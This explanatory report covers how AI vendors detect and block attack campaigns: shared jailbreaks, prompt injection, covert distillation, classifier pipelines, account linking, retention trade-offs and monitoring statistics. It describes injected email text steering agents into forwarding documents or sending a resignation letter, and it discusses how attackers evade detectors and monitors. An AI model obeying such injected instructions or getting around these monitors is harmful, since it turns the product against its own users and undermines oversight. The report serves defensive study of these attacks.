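# Detecting and blocking attack campaigns against deployed AI products

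## What is a rapid response system, and what does it defend against?

A rapid response system is the people, software and procedures an AI vendor uses to find new attacks on its product after they have begun and change the defences soon enough to limit the harm. The products are mostly large language models, which write text and computer code on request and run assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and agents, versions of those models that can also browse the web, read email or run other software. Vendors train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with malware, and put filters around them. Determined people get past both, and no vendor has found a way to stop that for good. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent inside it, its security chief Dane Stuckey therefore listed rapid response systems among the protections, as Fortune (2025) reported that October.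 These systems were meant to detect attack campaigns and block them quickly.

Suppose a vendor runs a chat assistant that should refuse to write phishing pages, which are fake login screens that thieves use to collect passwords. At 9 a.m. on Monday 2 March, someone finds a wording that gets the assistant to write one. By evening he has posted it in a chat group, and other people copy it. At 9 p.m. on Wednesday, an automatic check of stored conversations flags thirty unusual exchanges. At 9 a.m. on Thursday 5 March, an analyst reads a few of them, sees the same opening paragraph in each, and realises this is a new attack. She suspends the accounts involved. New people from the chat group keep using the wording from their own accounts until 3 p.m. on Friday, when engineers switch on a filter that blocks it.

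Time to detect is the interval from the first successful attack to the vendor's recognising it, here 72 hours. Time to block is the interval from recognition to a working countermeasure, here another 30 hours, so the attack worked for 102 hours. The vendor can establish the starting point only in hindsight, by searching old records for the wording. Thursday's suspensions do not count as a block, because the method still worked for anyone with a new account. A vendor that counted from Wednesday's flag to Thursday's suspensions could report twelve hours for the same events.

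### The five steps

The vendor in the story has to notice the attack, confirm that it is real, block it, extend the block to variants, and share what it learned. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published the fullest account of who does this work inside a company, so most of what follows comes from Anthropic's description of itself.

Vendors rely mostly on software to notice attacks. Classifiers, smaller automated systems that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful, check conversations as they happen. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers on stored traffic after the answers have gone out. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) names some obstacles to running the best detector on every answer before it is sent: products stream answers to the user while the model is still writing, heavy checks take computing power, and human review is slow. A vendor may therefore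 learn that an attack worked only after the attacker has what he wanted. Leads also come from people. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and open sources alongside its detection tools.

To confirm an attack, an investigator reads the activity and works out what the person was trying to do and how. She has to rule out a false positive, which is a harmless request, account or group that the system has flagged as an attack. For example, thirty students on a security course might trigger much the same alerts. Anthropic's investigators also try to establish who is behind the activity, where the evidence allows. The analyst in the story never learned who found the wording, but she could still block it.

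Blocking can mean banning accounts, but Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also describes milder measures. The company can warn a user or steer the model away from a harmful answer by adding instructions to the system prompt (the standing text that the model receives along with a conversation). In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer. The response to the March attack required both bans to remove the people behind it and filters to block their method.

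Suppose a member of the chat group then translates the wording into Portuguese on Sunday 8 March, and it works again. A filter that matches the English paragraph won't catch the translation, so the vendor has to train its classifier to recognize the technique behind the wording. On Anthropic's Safeguards team, which combines policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering staff, this would presumably fall to the data scientists and engineers. They don't have to wait for attackers to produce every rewording, because a language model can generate imitations from a single observed example, a method that Peng and colleagues tested in 2024.

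Anthropic's investigators then pass their findings to the people who maintain its classifiers, usage policies and product safeguards, and the Safeguards team works with those who train the next model. Anthropic also shares what it has learned with governments, threat intelligence partners and the public, "when relevant". It doesn't give a timeframe for any step in either account.

### Four kinds of campaign

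A campaign is a series of attacks on an AI product that share an operator, a purpose or a technique. Campaigns differ in what the attacker wants and whose account the attacker uses.

The March case is a shared jailbreak. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards should block. People who share one use it from their own accounts, and they may have nothing in common beyond having read the same post. Anthropic notes that some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour, while others unlock a wide range of harmful output. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour. Anthropic is most worried about those that extract detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field.

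Someone who misuses an AI product for hacking, fraud or propaganda wants working code, convincing messages to victims, or hundreds of political posts, and also works from accounts they control. They may not need a jailbreak, because any one of their requests can look like an honest customer's. Honest customers also ask for scripts that scan a network or polite reminders about an unpaid bill.

Illicit distillation is the covert collection of a model's answers in bulk, without permission, to train a competing model. The requests can be innocent, such as a school mathematics problem. The practice first harms the vendor, whose expensive work ends up in a rival's product. Operators need so many answers that they have reason to spread their requests over many accounts or buy access from a proxy service, a reseller that passes customers' requests to a model through accounts that hide who is asking.

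In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI product reads, and those instructions turn the product against its own user. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* gives the example of an agent that is sorting someone's email and opens a message with hidden text telling it to forward sensitive documents. TechInformed described a test in which OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation note. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while working and followed the instructions. OpenAI's defences flagged the attempt after an update.

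In a prompt injection attack like this, the account holder is the victim, so most of the usual response does not work. The vendor's telemetry (its records of requests, answers, classifier flags, and account, payment and network data) shows a real customer asking for something ordinary. Banning the account punishes the victim and does not stop the attacker, who may never have had an account. Checking customers' identities does not help either. The vendor has to find the hidden text and get the agent to ignore it, and someone may still have to deal with what the agent has already done, such as sending the resignation letter. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as writing that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

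### Single violations and tests before release

A campaign is a set of linked events. A single request for a phishing page that the filter refuses is a violation, and it needs little investigation. MITRE ATT&CK's *Campaigns*, part of a public catalogue of how hackers operate, defines a campaign as any group of intrusions over a specific period "with common targets and objectives". Its entries range from a five-day ransomware intrusion to an operation against American state governments that lasted from May 2021 to February 2022. Some entries name no culprit. STIX's *Defining Campaigns vs Threat Actors*, which explains a standard format for exchanging threat data, likewise distinguishes the activity from the entity behind it.

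The definition has to be looser for AI products. The people in the March chat group share a technique but no target or objective, so MITRE's wording would exclude them. Yet a vendor can stop them all with one change to a filter, which is a good practical reason to treat their activity as one campaign.

A long series of requests also gives the defender more chances to catch an attacker. Greenblatt (2024), in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, works through a case about biological weapons. Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of catching each dangerous query, and an attacker needs 100 such queries. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance per query and n is the number of queries, which gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The chance falls to about 40% for an attacker who needs ten queries, and 5% for one who needs a single answer. The formula assumes that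 each query's chance of being caught is independent of the others. A jailbreak that fools the monitor once will probably fool it again, so the defender's real odds are likely to be worse. Greenblatt hopes that reliably fooling several different monitors without getting banned will prove very hard. One reader replied that, with a sufficiently capable model, a handful of queries might be dangerous enough.

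Testing before release is part of preventive design, the measures in place before anyone has seen an attack. Testers try the attacks they can think of on a model that the public cannot yet use, whereas rapid response starts from an attack that somebody else thought of. Each informs the other. For example, while testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic concluded that the tool could help people produce and spread spam, so before launch the company built new ways to detect misuse and an option to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. The American standards agency NIST draws a similar boundary for computer security in general. In its 2024 draft guidance, finalised in April 2025 (NIST, 2025), the response cycle consists of detecting, responding and recovering. Preparation is separate from that cycle, and lessons from each incident are used to improve both.

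OpenAI uses the term more broadly. The "rapid response loop" it describes for Atlas can begin with its own automated red team, software that attacks the product on the company's behalf. When the red team finds a new class of prompt injection, OpenAI trains the agent against it and strengthens the agent's surrounding safeguards. This is worth doing, but it is closer to very fast prevention, because there may have been no successful outside attack from which to measure time to detect. Readers should check whether a vendor's claimed response speed measures this kind of prevention or the response to an outside attack.

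### Where the idea came from

Large websites were working this way long before chatbots. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a cycle of four phases. First the attack runs undetected, then the defender detects it and prepares a response, then the defence holds, and finally the attacker changes his method. The first two phases correspond to time to detect and time to block. The defender tries to shorten them and lengthen the other two, for example by hiding a suspected phisher's messages from everyone but the phisher. The paper charts one phishing attack that the system detected in the eighth hour, after the attacker had begun using captured accounts to capture more.

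Because attacks can grow that quickly, they concluded that speed can matter more than accuracy. They would rather accept a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. By early 2011, Facebook also had a dedicated team for the worst threats, called Recon & Response.

The parallel with Facebook is weaker for user feedback, which Stein and colleagues counted as one of their two great advantages because people who receive spam report it. A user who jailbreaks a model wanted the result, so nobody in the conversation reports it. That leaves an AI vendor mainly with Facebook's other advantage, a view of the traffic as a whole.

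The second source of the idea was the poor record of fixed defences. Peng and colleagues cite representation rerouting, a method meant to stop a model producing harmful output by changing its internal workings, which attackers publicly broke within hours of its release. They feared a repeat of computer vision, where a decade of work and thousands of papers on similar attacks had brought "limited progress". More recent detectors have also been vulnerable to attack. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tested four detectors against attacks tailored to each. Against one of them, 78% of attempts on one older open model and 90% on another obtained harmful output and escaped detection. Researchers have turned to detectors that learn in use. *From static to adaptive* (2025) describes one with a memory bank of past attacks, and *GuardrailAgent*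 (2026) reports one that began with no stored knowledge and raised its detection rate from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 hostile prompts.

Greenblatt's essay *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, published on 16 January 2024, is an early statement of rapid response for language models. It grew out of a comment from December 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September 2023, had already promised "rapid response to model vulnerabilities" for a future class of more dangerous models. On learning of a jailbreak that could enable a catastrophe, Anthropic would patch it promptly, for example within half the time in which the harm could realistically occur. If an attacker would need the model's help for ten weeks, Anthropic would have five weeks to patch the jailbreak. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy several times, reaching version 3.4 in July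 2026.

The essay added a proposal for an automated system that reads the forums where people trade jailbreaks, tests the latest ones, and trains the classifier on those that work. A human must approve the updated classifier before it goes live. The essay also warns that attackers might plant false reports to corrupt the training data. It lists the system as an optional extra; the main plan relies on monitoring, human audits and bans. The version on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, credits Greenblatt with most of the text and Buck Shlegeris with some contributions. Later that year, Peng and colleagues named the approach "jailbreak rapid response", built a benchmark for it, and thanked Shlegeris, among others, for advice on the project's direction. They cautioned that relying on response alone may fail where a single harmful answer can do great damage. Anthropic adopted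 rapid response as one of three layers when it activated stronger protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The layers are making jailbreaks harder, detecting those that succeed, and continuing to improve the defences, because Anthropic expects people to find new jailbreaks.

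## What can a vendor see, and when does a signal justify action?

The analyst who caught the March phishing attack worked from an automatic flag and thirty stored conversations. She might also have heard about it from someone who reads hackers' chat groups, or from a bank whose customers had typed their passwords into one of the fake pages. Those warnings would have reached her on different days, and some of them would never have come for another kind of attack.

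### Where warnings come from

Classifiers that run during a conversation give the earliest warning. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes language-model classifiers that read both the request and the answer and can block a harmful answer while it is being generated. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and plainly acceptable uses. These classifiers covered only biological weapons at first, and Anthropic runs others alongside them for other harms.

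Before releasing its new classifiers, Anthropic tested them on attacks from a bug bounty on an earlier version, using only those that had drawn out at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of these attacks. Because Anthropic already had the attacks, the figure is a poor guide to how the classifiers will handle new ones. Anthropic also warned that its production classifiers may be easier to beat than those in its large public test, because they are smaller and have a lower target for false positives. Even a good live classifier will struggle with an attack in which no single message looks wrong.

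Offline monitoring comes later but catches more. Anthropic uses it to find jailbreaks in use, estimate how often they get past the live classifiers, and count false positives. In the March example, sixty hours passed between the first successful attack and the flag.

Some misuse, such as a propaganda operation, is visible only across many interactions. To monitor for hacking and to monitor use of the tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic has a model summarize each interaction, then checks the summaries for signs of misuse across the account. Summaries lose detail, which may include an odd phrase that would have revealed an attacker.

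A vendor can spot signs of misuse in account, payment and network data before anyone reads a conversation. It can block a fraudulent account at sign-up, or notice that a quiet account has become very busy. These data are also the main evidence for linking separate accounts. They are much less useful against a patient operator who keeps to normal volumes, and they can mislead when the attacker is using somebody else's access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals the company suspects of ties to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole a victim's API keys, which software uses like passwords to access an AI model, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The payment records for that key would have pointed to a genuine customer.

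A bug bounty can reveal an attack method before any attacker has used it. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimated that a skilled tester needed about 50 hours to find a good one, so the top payment came to about $520 an hour. The company planned to watch black markets for signs that jailbreaks were worth more than that. It also runs its offline classifiers on the bounty hunters' traffic. Because it knows this traffic contains attacks, it can count how many the classifiers miss, which is very hard to do with ordinary users' traffic.

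The bounty didn't cover fraud, propaganda or the bulk copying of answers, and it depended on the finder choosing to report. A paid report also doesn't show that the finder has stopped attacking. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected ordinary software bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had also broken into and extorted.

Partners can see things missing from a vendor's own records. A security firm may find malware on a victim's computer and recognise that a model wrote it, though by then the attacker has usually finished using the model. Government testers work at an earlier stage, and Anthropic credits the American and British AI testing bodies, CAISI and AISI, with findings that "materially improved the security" of its systems.

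Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked API keys. In March, the finder posted his wording on Monday evening, so a firm with someone in the chat group could have warned the vendor two days before the automatic check did. But this monitoring misses any jailbreak that its finder keeps to himself. Anthropic thinks a would-be weapon maker is unlikely to find or buy a good private jailbreak well before the bounty hunters and the people who post jailbreaks publicly. That may be right, but it is hard to test, because a private jailbreak that worked and went unnoticed would not appear in the evidence.

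Users can also report harmful answers. OpenAI promises in *Transparency & content moderation* to review reports "as quickly as possible". The advocacy group CCDH tested that promise in September 2025 and published the results in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, obtained harmful answers about self-harm and eating disorders, and reported them. The lack of replies doesn't prove that nobody read the reports, but it gives outsiders little reason to keep sending them.

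### From an automatic filter to a person

Vendors usually run a low-compute check on everything, use a stronger model to review whatever that check flags, and send the cases that still look suspicious to human investigators.

The check that needs the fewest resources is an exact match. In hash-matching, software reduces an uploaded image to a short digital fingerprint and looks for it in a database of known illegal images. This makes few mistakes but can't recognise new images. Of the 15,079 child-safety reports that Anthropic sent to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for images not yet in the database. OpenAI lists hash-matching, blocklists, classifiers and reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) as tools it uses. It says staff may review what these tools flag,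 but doesn't give the order in which it uses them or their error rates.

Error rates matter a great deal because attacks are rare. Suppose a vendor handles 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its first classifier catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests. A stronger model then rechecks every flagged request and keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

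| | Attacks | Harmless requests | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 950 | 99,999 | 0.94% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 855 | 1,000 | 46% |

The last column is the number of attacks divided by the total number of attacks and harmless requests. Even if a classifier wrongly flags only one harmless request in a thousand, more than 99 out of 100 flags are mistakes. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When what you are looking for is rare enough, even a small error rate on everything else produces far more false flags than correct ones.

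At five minutes per flag, reviewing everything the classifier flags would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days. The second check reduces that to about 20 people but raises the number of missed attacks from 50 a day to 145.

The 46% also depends on the optimistic assumption that the second model can easily tell which of the first model's flags are mistakes. Two language models may well wrongly flag the same harmless request. If the second check kept 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, only about 8% of the remaining flags would be real. The share would be even lower for the rarest attacks, which include some of the most dangerous. With ten attacks a day instead of 1,000, the original two checks would leave roughly nine real flags and a thousand false ones.

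False flags affect some users more than others. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on new jailbreaks, its false-positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought that more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably fix this. Until then, a biologist could trigger such a filter several times in a morning, while most customers never notice it.

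This matters because vendors give more weight to repeated flags. If false flags occurred independently on 0.1% of requests, an honest customer who sends 20 requests a day would get three or more in a day about once in 890,000 days. Three flags in a day would then be strong evidence against an account. For the biologist they are weak evidence, because whatever set off the first flag is likely to set off the next two, so somebody has to look at what she is working on.

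The certainty a vendor needs depends on the action it plans to take. If it acted on every flag from the first classifier, it would interfere with about 105 harmless requests for each attack. That might be acceptable if the interference is slight. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes a mild form of interference in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. When the safeguards flag a question on hacking, biology or chemistry, they can pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions. Most users in those sessions are presumably not attackers, and they still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

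Closing an account is more serious, since a company can lose a working day or more. Even after the second check in the example, a vendor that banned on every flag would ban accounts over slightly more harmless requests than attacks, so there is good reason for a person to review the flagged message and the account's history first. Anthropic says it investigates patterns of violations before taking further measures against an account, and reserves termination for severe cases. OpenAI weighs severity and past violations. For fraud, OpenAI's investigators have also searched for suspicious activity themselves, so a case needn't begin with a classifier's flag.

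### What investigators lose when vendors keep less

An investigator can read only what the vendor has kept, and customers have good reasons to want the vendor to keep very little. Law firms, hospitals and banks put other people's confidential information into these products.

As a compromise, a vendor can let staff study patterns of use without reading individual chats. Anthropic's insights tool, known as Clio, does this by grouping Claude conversations into broad topics. It could show a sudden rise in requests about login pages, but an analyst would still need to read some of the conversations to learn whether the cause was an attack or something harmless, such as a new web design course.

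Some business customers have contracts under which the vendor keeps no content. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which the company doesn't retain an eligible customer's prompts or answers after processing the request, and its staff can't review them. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps for manual review and reporting. Live classifiers still work under such a contract, but they judge each interaction separately. OpenAI acknowledges that this isn't enough for some serious risks, such as people who repeatedly probe the safeguards or disguise a threat as routine research.

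Anthropic adopted a stricter policy in response to the same problem. From June 2026 it required prompts and answers to be kept for at least 30 days for Fable 5 and for Mythos 5, a model open only to approved partners. At that point customers could not use either model with zero retention, even through other companies' clouds. According to Forrester, the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, and Anthropic logs human access to the data and doesn't train on it. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* also listed versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models. The company's reason for the rule is that some misuse "only become[s] detectable across many requests". Automated systems review the stored data by default, and Anthropic deletes it after the retention period unless it must be kept for a safety investigation or by law.

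Thirty days would certainly be long enough in the March example, because the vendor recognised the attack within three days. It may not be long enough in the weapons case, because Anthropic expects a would-be weapon maker to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. If the first flag came in the tenth week, the queries from the first five weeks would already be gone. An investigation can preserve only the queries that have not been deleted when it starts.

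Customers objected to the rule, and both companies looked for a way around the conflict. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two approaches in August, when OpenAI announced a test of what it calls Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives an alert with the type and severity of the activity, but its staff never see the text, even after the system flags activity. The company planned to begin rolling it out and publish a technical paper in September.

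Anthropic followed with a similar plan. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls and will roll out in phases from autumn 2026. Anthropic's employees won't review the data, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reported. Many of these customers restrict who may see privileged legal papers or drug safety reports, and already have staff cleared to read them. In the meantime, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. It can withdraw this arrangement if someone misuses it.

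With only a category and a severity, the March analyst would have known that something involving phishing had happened. She couldn't have seen that thirty conversations began with the same paragraph, which was how she recognized a new attack. She couldn't have searched old records for the attack's first use, so the vendor would never have learned how long detection took. The engineers would have had no example from which to build a filter, and the analyst couldn't have discovered whether the flag was a mistake.

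Under OpenAI's system, the customer can fill these gaps by sharing the relevant records. An honest company would probably do so gladly if its key had been stolen or it wanted to clear its name, but a customer who is the attacker won't. OpenAI limits zero retention to eligible customers, which should keep out most attackers, but it then relies on its initial judgement of the customer to make up for what it can't see later.

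### How often do vendors ban the wrong people?

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans every six months, along with appeals and reversals.

| Report and period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
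| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about twenty-five-fold. This could be because Anthropic became careless, because its review process became more generous, or because it undid one badly aimed sweep. The published totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The ban totals also mix different offences. The two reports up to mid-2025 count bans for breaking the usage policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. Later reports add bans for breaching the terms of service or the rules on which countries may use the product. Someone who logged in from an unsupported country therefore goes into the same total as someone who wrote malware. Anthropic doesn't say how many bans came from attack campaigns, how many accounts belonged to the same operator, how many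 belonged to paying customers, or how long appeals took. Without at least some of this information, it's hard to say what the jump to 11.4 million means for security.

The reversal rate also covers only bans that were appealed, so it isn't the error rate for all bans. In early 2026 there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 banned accounts. An operator with thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, while an honest user may give up and go to a competitor. The figures don't support applying the 10.6% reversal rate to all 11.4 million bans, which would give 1.2 million mistakes. The 42,000 reversals are best read as a rough minimum for the number of mistaken bans.

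For comparison, the European Commission reports that online platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own procedures under the EU's Digital Services Act. These platforms mostly moderate posts, and a deleted post is easier to judge than a pattern of behaviour spread over weeks of private conversations. Anthropic's lower reversal rate might mean that its original decisions are better or that it reviews appeals more strictly.

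OpenAI publishes less information. Its *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026 lists 146 government requests for user content and 126,597 child-safety reports, but no total for bans or appeals. It publishes more detail for the EU, where the law requires it. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI says it counts warnings as suspensions of service and that one piece of content can produce several recorded actions, so the suspension figures are higher than the number of people who lost access. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law.

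Someone who loses an account by mistake depends on the appeals process to get it back. OpenAI says it "may" tell users why it acted against them, and that it will restore access if an appeal succeeds. *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on the company's forum, quotes a support agent as saying that staff couldn't reopen a final decision, even if the reviewer had made it "before a broader fix was in place". The post is one user's unverified report, but if it's accurate, OpenAI had found a fault affecting more than one customer, and some people whose appeals it had already rejected had no way to regain access.

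## How are separate accounts and requests recognised as one campaign?

Banning one account barely slows an operator who has hundreds more. The vendor has to work out which other accounts belong to the same operator, without including customers whose activity merely looks similar. This was easy for the analyst in the March example because thirty conversations opened with the same paragraph. Operators who expect vendors to look for such similarities leave fewer of them.

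Someone may also spread a harmful project over dozens of conversations in a single account, and each conversation would look harmless to an analyst who read only that one.

### Shared cards, addresses, timing and wording

If forty accounts opened within the same hour, paid with the same two cards, connected from neighbouring network addresses and went inactive at the same time every night, an investigator would suspect a single operator before reading any of their requests.

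Accounts that share a payment card or IP address may still not belong to one campaign. A company may pay for two hundred employees' accounts with one card, and a university may route thousands of students through a handful of IP addresses. Combining signals helps less than one might expect, because colleagues who share a card usually share a network and office hours too. The most useful link is one that an ordinary office wouldn't produce, such as a single card paying for forty accounts that claim forty different employers.

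Identical wording can link separate accounts. The largest distillation campaign that Anthropic had reported by September 2026 ran through more than 3,500 accounts, which the company connected because they all used one fixed prompt (Khilar, 2026, *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*). Honest businesses also use fixed prompts when their software puts each customer's question into the same template, so an investigator would still want to know what the template is for.

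Timing has a longer history in fraud detection. Khilar's survey of earlier work includes systems that detect fake social media accounts by their synchronised activity, and others that match new accounts to ones a platform has banned.

Hiding all these links takes money and effort. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that every new account may need its own payment method and verification, and that switching between accounts can itself create unusual patterns. They suggest that vendors make disposable identities harder to obtain. A well-funded operator can still hide the links, though, and the vendor can then connect the accounts only through the questions themselves.

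### Searching the questions alone

In an October 2026 preprint on illicit distillation, Khilar, an independent researcher, tested how much a vendor can learn when no payment, network or device data connects the accounts in a campaign. One operator controls fifty accounts, which together send about 1,640 questions a week. Each sends about 33, roughly as many as an ordinary user, so none stands out by volume. The vendor has the text of every question from every account, and the traffic from earlier weeks.

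The monitor begins by giving each account a topic fingerprint. A small language model turns every question into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that questions on similar subjects get similar lists. The monitor then computes several hundred sums for each account, of the form

ρ = Σ exp(−i ω·φ(x)),

where φ(x) is the embedding of question x, ω is a randomly chosen probe, and the sum runs over all the account's questions. Each term is an arrow of length one, and its direction depends on the subject of the question. If an account keeps returning to one subject, its arrows point the same way and add up to a long one. If it wanders between subjects, they mostly cancel.

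Some subjects are always popular, so a long arrow isn't suspicious in itself. The monitor compares each fingerprint with the previous four weeks of ordinary traffic. For an account that sent n questions, it subtracts n times the average contribution of one recent question, then rescales the result by how much such sums normally vary. The result measures how far the account deviates from recent traffic. The comparison period moves forward each week because people's interests change.

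To find accounts that deviate in similar ways, the monitor next measures the similarity between every pair of deviations and extracts the strongest shared pattern, called the top eigenvector. The accounts that contribute most to this pattern become the suspected group. Khilar's early version gave more weight to accounts with large deviations, so a single user who asked only about chemistry homework could dominate the search. A later version gives every account the same weight by using only the direction of its deviation, and it ignores each account's similarity to itself. Fifty accounts that all lean towards school mathematics then stand out as a group, even if each leans only slightly.

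Finally, the monitor scores the suspected group and compares the score with a threshold. A group scores highly when its questions concentrate on a broad subject but are not near-copies of one another. To set the threshold, Khilar ran the same calculation on whole past weeks and chose the score that only 1% of them exceeded.

Simulations of normal traffic have to use whole weeks. Shuffling accounts or questions from different weeks would be quicker, but it would separate students who all ask about the same assignment the night before it is due. The simulated weeks would then look calmer than real ones, and the threshold would be too low. Thresholds also became outdated. Those that Khilar set once, on early weeks, produced alarms in 12% of later weeks that contained no campaign, when the intended rate was 1%.

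### What the monitor caught

Khilar tested this on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each scrambled network address as an account. Khilar used about a million user messages from April 2023 to April 2024 for development, and adjusted the design after seeing the results, so those results were bound to look better than they should. Khilar therefore ran the final version once, unchanged, on 17 later weeks from May to September 2024.

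To simulate a campaign, Khilar replaced fifty accounts in a week of traffic with fifty that sent problems from a public mathematics dataset. A detection counted only if the alarm went off with the campaign present and did not go off on the same traffic without it.

| Version of the monitor | Campaign using only dataset problems | Half the questions ordinary | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights accounts by size of deviation | 86% | 0% | 1.8% |
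| Uses direction only | 100% | 57% | 1.9% |
| Uses direction only and checks up to 20 groups | 97% | 0% | 1.9% |

The middle columns show the percentage of weeks in which each version detected the campaign. Monitors that judged each account separately detected at most 1% of such campaigns in the development weeks, and Khilar didn't run them on the later weeks. Looking at accounts jointly detects far more campaigns, at least when the operator makes no effort to blend in.

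When half of the campaign's questions were ordinary ones, only the direction-only version still worked. Its 57% is a rough figure, because it fell to 50% with a different random draw of the campaign, and rose to 89% with another embedding model and to 96% when the monitor examined each week's whole population of accounts.

An alarm also identifies only part of the campaign. In the development weeks, at least 94% of the accounts flagged by the size-weighted version belonged to the campaign, but they made up only 12% to 31% of its accounts. The investigator could start from these accounts but would need other evidence to find the rest.

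The method works better when some of the campaign's accounts are already known. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, as a shared card might provide, Khilar looked for the accounts with the most similar deviations and recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign. These figures are optimistic because the test used the campaign's known size and a threshold that a vendor couldn't have set in practice. They still suggest that vendors should use question monitoring to find more accounts linked to those they have already identified, as well as to search for links when they have no known accounts.

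### The benign-coordination barrier

Even in a week with no attack, some group of users always looks unusually coordinated. Homework deadlines, news events and company scripts all produce such groups. A monitor can pick out a campaign only if the campaign is more distinctive than these groups.

A campaign sets off the alarm when its score exceeds a threshold that Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier. The barrier is set so that the week's most distinctive group of ordinary users scores at or below it in 99% of weeks, which corresponds to a permitted false-alarm rate, α, of 1%.

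Because the barrier depends entirely on honest customers, a vendor can measure it before seeing any attack. The vendor also has to keep measuring it, because coordination among ordinary accounts can change within the same product. On one of Khilar's measures, it was 1.14 times the level expected by chance in the development weeks and 2.22 times in the later weeks.

Two results show how much the barrier limits detection. The first concerns ordinary users who behave exactly like the campaign. Suppose such users appear in 10% of weeks, perhaps because several teams at one company test models on mathematics problems. Out of 1,000 weeks without an attack, 100 contain these lookalikes. With the false-alarm rate α set at 1%, the monitor can raise alarms in only 10 of the 1,000 weeks. Even if all 10 alarms fall in lookalike weeks, the monitor flags only 10% of those weeks. A week with the real campaign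 produces the same pattern, so the chance of detecting it is also at most 10%.

In general, if lookalikes appear in a share π of weeks and the vendor accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, any test that uses only the questions has at most an α/π chance of detecting the campaign (its power). To raise this limit to 50% in the example, the vendor would have to accept false alarms in 5% of weeks.

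Proxy services are hard to detect from questions alone because the questions come from ordinary customers. Khilar didn't simulate a proxy service, but there may be a way to detect one. For example, an account that mixes several people's conversations could look less coherent than one person's account.

The other result is more encouraging. If a campaign differs from ordinary traffic even slightly, and it continues, the evidence builds up. Let D be the average evidence from one week, which statisticians call the relative entropy between scores with and without the campaign. When D is 0.5, a typical week's score is about 1.65 times as likely if the campaign is present as if it is absent, since e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. These ratios multiply from week to week, so their logarithms add. To keep the chance of a false alarm at α, the vendor waits until the total reaches about ln(1/α). The average wait is therefore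 about

ln(1/α) / D weeks.

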